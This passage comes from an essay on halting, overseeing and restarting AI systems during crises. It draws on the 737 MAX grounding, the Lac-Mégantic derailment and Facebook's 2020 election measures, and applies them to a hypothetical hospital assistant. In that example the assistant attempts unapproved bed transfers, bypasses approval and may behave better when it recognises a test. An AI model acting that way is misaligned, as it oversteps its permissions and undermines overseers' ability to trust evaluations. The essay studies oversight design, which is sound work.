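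The drawback is that a legislature can fail to act for reasons unrelated to the emergency, so the body that has to consent at the hospital network should be small and on call. The privacy officer and a patient representative could serve, and each would need a deputy. If neither they nor their deputies answered, the extra permissions would end. That is tolerable only because staff could go back to approving each bed reservation themselves.

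### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

A date is a poor way to end a halt, because a fault does not repair itself by Thursday. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft until Boeing could show that it had corrected specified faults. Different organisations held the successive steps:

| Step | Who held it | What they did |
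|---|---|---|
| Halt | National aviation authorities | China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March |
| Investigation | Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators, with American help | Found that software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor |
| Fix | Boeing | Made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots able to overcome it; also changed wiring and training |
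| Validation | The FAA, working with Canadian, European and Brazilian authorities | Ran simulator sessions and test flights, had airline pilots try the new procedures, and took public comments |
| Return | Each national authority, then each airline | The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020; airlines had to modify each aircraft and retrain pilots before flying it |

Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished its software update. The next month, FAA pilots in a simulator found another fault, in how the flight computers could move the tail, and Boeing had to do more work. If the grounding had expired that spring, or if Boeing had been allowed to certify its own repair, the planes might have returned to service with that fault. In December, when Boeing was still predicting an early return, the FAA's head told the company's chief executive that the timetable was unrealistic. The grounding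 lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

The FAA was not fully independent, because it had left much of the aircraft's original approval to Boeing employees and was now reviewing the results of its earlier decisions. The other authorities were a useful check because they could refuse to follow the FAA. European regulators waited until January 2021 to clear the aircraft, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

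Proof of a fix also covers only the specified fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that it had stopped its model from making unapproved transfers without showing whether the model leaked records.

### A stopped train at Lac-Mégantic

Someone has to look after a system until it returns to routine operation. On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running because its compressor supplied the air brakes. After he had gone to a hotel, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down the engine and put out the fire. The engineer phoned to ask whether he should go back and start another locomotive, and the railway's controller told him he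 didn't need to.

With the engine off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Less than an hour after the firefighters left, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes.

The firefighters dealt with the hazard they could see, but nobody at the scene knew what the running engine had been holding in place. Halting an AI system can cause similar problems. For example, the hospital assistant might renew its hold on each reserved bed every 15 minutes. If staff halt it, the holds lapse, and a ward may give away a bed while the intended patient is in an ambulance.

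A halt needs a named person who stays responsible for the system while it is off, and a list of everything the system was maintaining. That person should check again an hour later, since some effects take time to appear.

### Facebook and the 2020 election

Facebook prepared what it called "break glass" measures for the American election in November 2020. It slowed the spread of posts that its software flagged as likely to break its rules, gave established news publishers more prominence and restricted some political groups. In December, the company confirmed that it had reversed the change favouring established publishers. It also relaxed other measures. On 6 January 2021, as a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result, staff restored several of the measures. Administrators of some groups had to approve posts before they appeared, and software closed comments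 where hate speech or incitement rose.

Facebook imposed, withdrew and restored the measures without needing anyone else's agreement. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, said the company had put growth ahead of safety once the election was over. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that the company had adjusted the measures as the signals changed and had kept the ones it needed into February. He said it was wrong to blame the riot on the removal of measures.

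The withdrawal does not deserve much blame for the riot, because people also organised on other platforms and some groups had grown quickly while the measures were in force. But the timing is hard to defend. Facebook knew in December that Congress would meet on 6 January and that the new president would take office on 20 January. The company could have kept its measures until the transfer of power was complete, since that was the event people were threatening to disrupt. Lawful posts would have continued to reach fewer people, but reviewing each measure separately would have limited that harm.

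The hospital network could make the same mistake by ending its crisis regime when the shaking stops or when journalists leave. Its exit conditions should depend on whether the problem that justified the regime persists, such as patients arriving faster than staff can place them.

### Demobilisation and review

To wind down an ICS operation, a demobilisation unit in the Planning section drafts a plan that sets the order in which people and equipment leave. Each departing crew takes a check-out form to the parts of the organisation that issued its radios, vehicles and supplies or recorded its hours, and each part signs for what it issued or recorded. The commander approves the releases, because a crew that leaves too soon may have to return the next day.

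An AI deployment could use the same form for permissions. After the earthquake, the hospital network would have to cancel dozens of volunteers' log-ins, revoke the key that lets the assistant change the bed register, restore the loosened privacy filter and recover any copies of patients' records that investigators made. Whoever controls each item would sign only after testing that the change worked, for example by checking that an old log-in fails. The network should first stop new direct reservations, wait until the last patient with a reserved bed has arrived, and only then revoke the key.

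An after-action review follows. The participants compare what they planned with what happened, work out why the two differed, and give each correction an owner and a deadline. Reasonable evidence supports such reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about a quarter on average. Many of the teams studied were in training or simulations, where they could soon try the same task again. A hospital network may wait years for its next earthquake, so it should rehearse the corrections.

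Reviewers should also consider which temporary changes to make permanent. Staff may have found that requiring one doctor to approve a transfer works as well as requiring two. But the network should adopt that change through its ordinary process, and people who were not in charge during the crisis should examine the evidence.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Using the same threshold to start and end crisis operation can make a system switch back and forth. Suppose 25 patients an hour need beds. Staff can place 20 an hour under normal approvals and 30 when the assistant reserves beds directly. The network checks the queue every hour, turns direct reservations on when more than 40 patients are waiting, and turns them off at 40 or fewer.

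Suppose 42 patients are waiting and the permission comes on. An hour later the queue is down to 37 and the permission goes off. After another hour the queue is back at 42 and the permission comes on again. If this pattern continued, the network would switch regimes 24 times a day, and at each switch somebody could miss a message or leave a setting half changed.

If the network instead turns the permission off only when 20 or fewer are waiting, the queue takes five hours to fall from 42 to 17 and another five to climb back, so there are about five switches a day. That is better, but the network still leaves crisis operation too early. The queue shrank because the assistant was reserving beds, so its length is little evidence of how staff would cope without the assistant.

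The network could solve this by adding a second exit condition. It could require that no more than 20 patients an hour are arriving, which is the number staff can place under normal approvals. The permission would then stay on until the surge has passed. Facebook faced a similar difficulty, since a quiet period under emergency measures may only mean that the measures are working.

There are further reasons to require more evidence for ending a halt than for starting one. People usually halt a system in a hurry, and the earlier formula lets them do so at a low probability of harm, but they can take more care over a restart. A halted system also produces no new signs of trouble, so their absence doesn't show that the problem is fixed. If the network halts its assistant when the chance of serious harm exceeds 3.8%, it might restart it only when investigators put the chance below 1%. With a single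 threshold, one ambiguous log entry could stop the assistant and the next could restart it.

A wide gap between the thresholds carries a different risk when the crisis regime grants extra powers, because those powers stay in force longer. They should therefore end as soon as the exit conditions are met, and no later than the expiry date unless they are renewed.

### Who should certify an AI system's return

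Boeing's engineers could write down exactly when MCAS would act, but nobody can do that for a large AI model. Retraining a model to remove one fault may also introduce another, so a certifier has to rely more on tests and on limits outside the model, such as software that rejects any transfer without a doctor's approval.

A test must be large to give much evidence about a rare fault. Suppose the assistant attempted one unapproved transfer in a night of 2,000 tasks. As a rule of thumb, if a fault does not appear in *n* independent trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is now below one in 2,000 would therefore take about 6,000 tasks without the fault, or three nights' work. Even that would be weak evidence if the trials were easier than real work, or if the model behaved better because it recognised a test.

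For a serious incident, the work could be divided much as it was for the 737 MAX:

| Step | Who should hold it | What they must show or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the fault | The developer, with logs from the hospital network | What happened, and which other customers it could affect |
| Make the repair | The developer | What changed in the model and in the limits around it |
| Certify the repair | An evaluator whom the developer neither employs nor can dismiss | That the old version reproduces the fault, and the repaired one does not under the same conditions |
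| Accept the system back | The network's chief medical officer | That the remaining risk is acceptable for its patients and staff can still work without the assistant |
| Restart it | The incident commander | Which functions return first, and what would stop them again |

The certifier should not be the person who ordered the halt, because that person may be reluctant to admit that it was needless. Nor should it be anyone who loses money while the halt lasts. A government agency that ordered the halt should accept the evaluator's finding or give reasons for rejecting it. For a small fault that affected nobody outside the company, an outside evaluator would be excessive, and a safety reviewer from another team could certify the repair.

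A deployment can return to routine operation in stages, as Fable 5 did. The hospital assistant could first summarise records, then propose transfers for doctors to check, and resume its other work only after 6,000 tasks without an attempt to bypass approval. The hospitals could still use it for some work during those three nights, so gathering the extra evidence would disrupt them less than a full halt.

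Delay still costs money. Suppose keeping the assistant off costs $200,000 a day and a mistaken restart would cost $10 million. Another day of testing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than two percentage points. If the first day lowers it from 10% to 4%, it saves $600,000 on average and is worth the wait. If the second day lowers it only from 4% to 2.5%, it saves $150,000 on average, which is less than the day costs.

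On the night of an earthquake, a day without the assistant might cost $1 million, and even the first day of testing would cost more than it was worth. The network might then reasonably restart a doubtful system with fewer functions and a doctor checking every transfer. The evaluator should still report the 10% risk truthfully and let the chief medical officer decide whether to accept it, because adjusting the findings to suit the emergency would deprive the hospital of information it needs to make that decision.

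The evaluator also needs a deadline, perhaps 24 hours for a first answer. If the evaluator misses it, the network should be able to turn to a second evaluator it has chosen beforehand. The suspect functions should stay off in the meantime, because silence from an evaluator is no better evidence of a repair than silence from the assistant.
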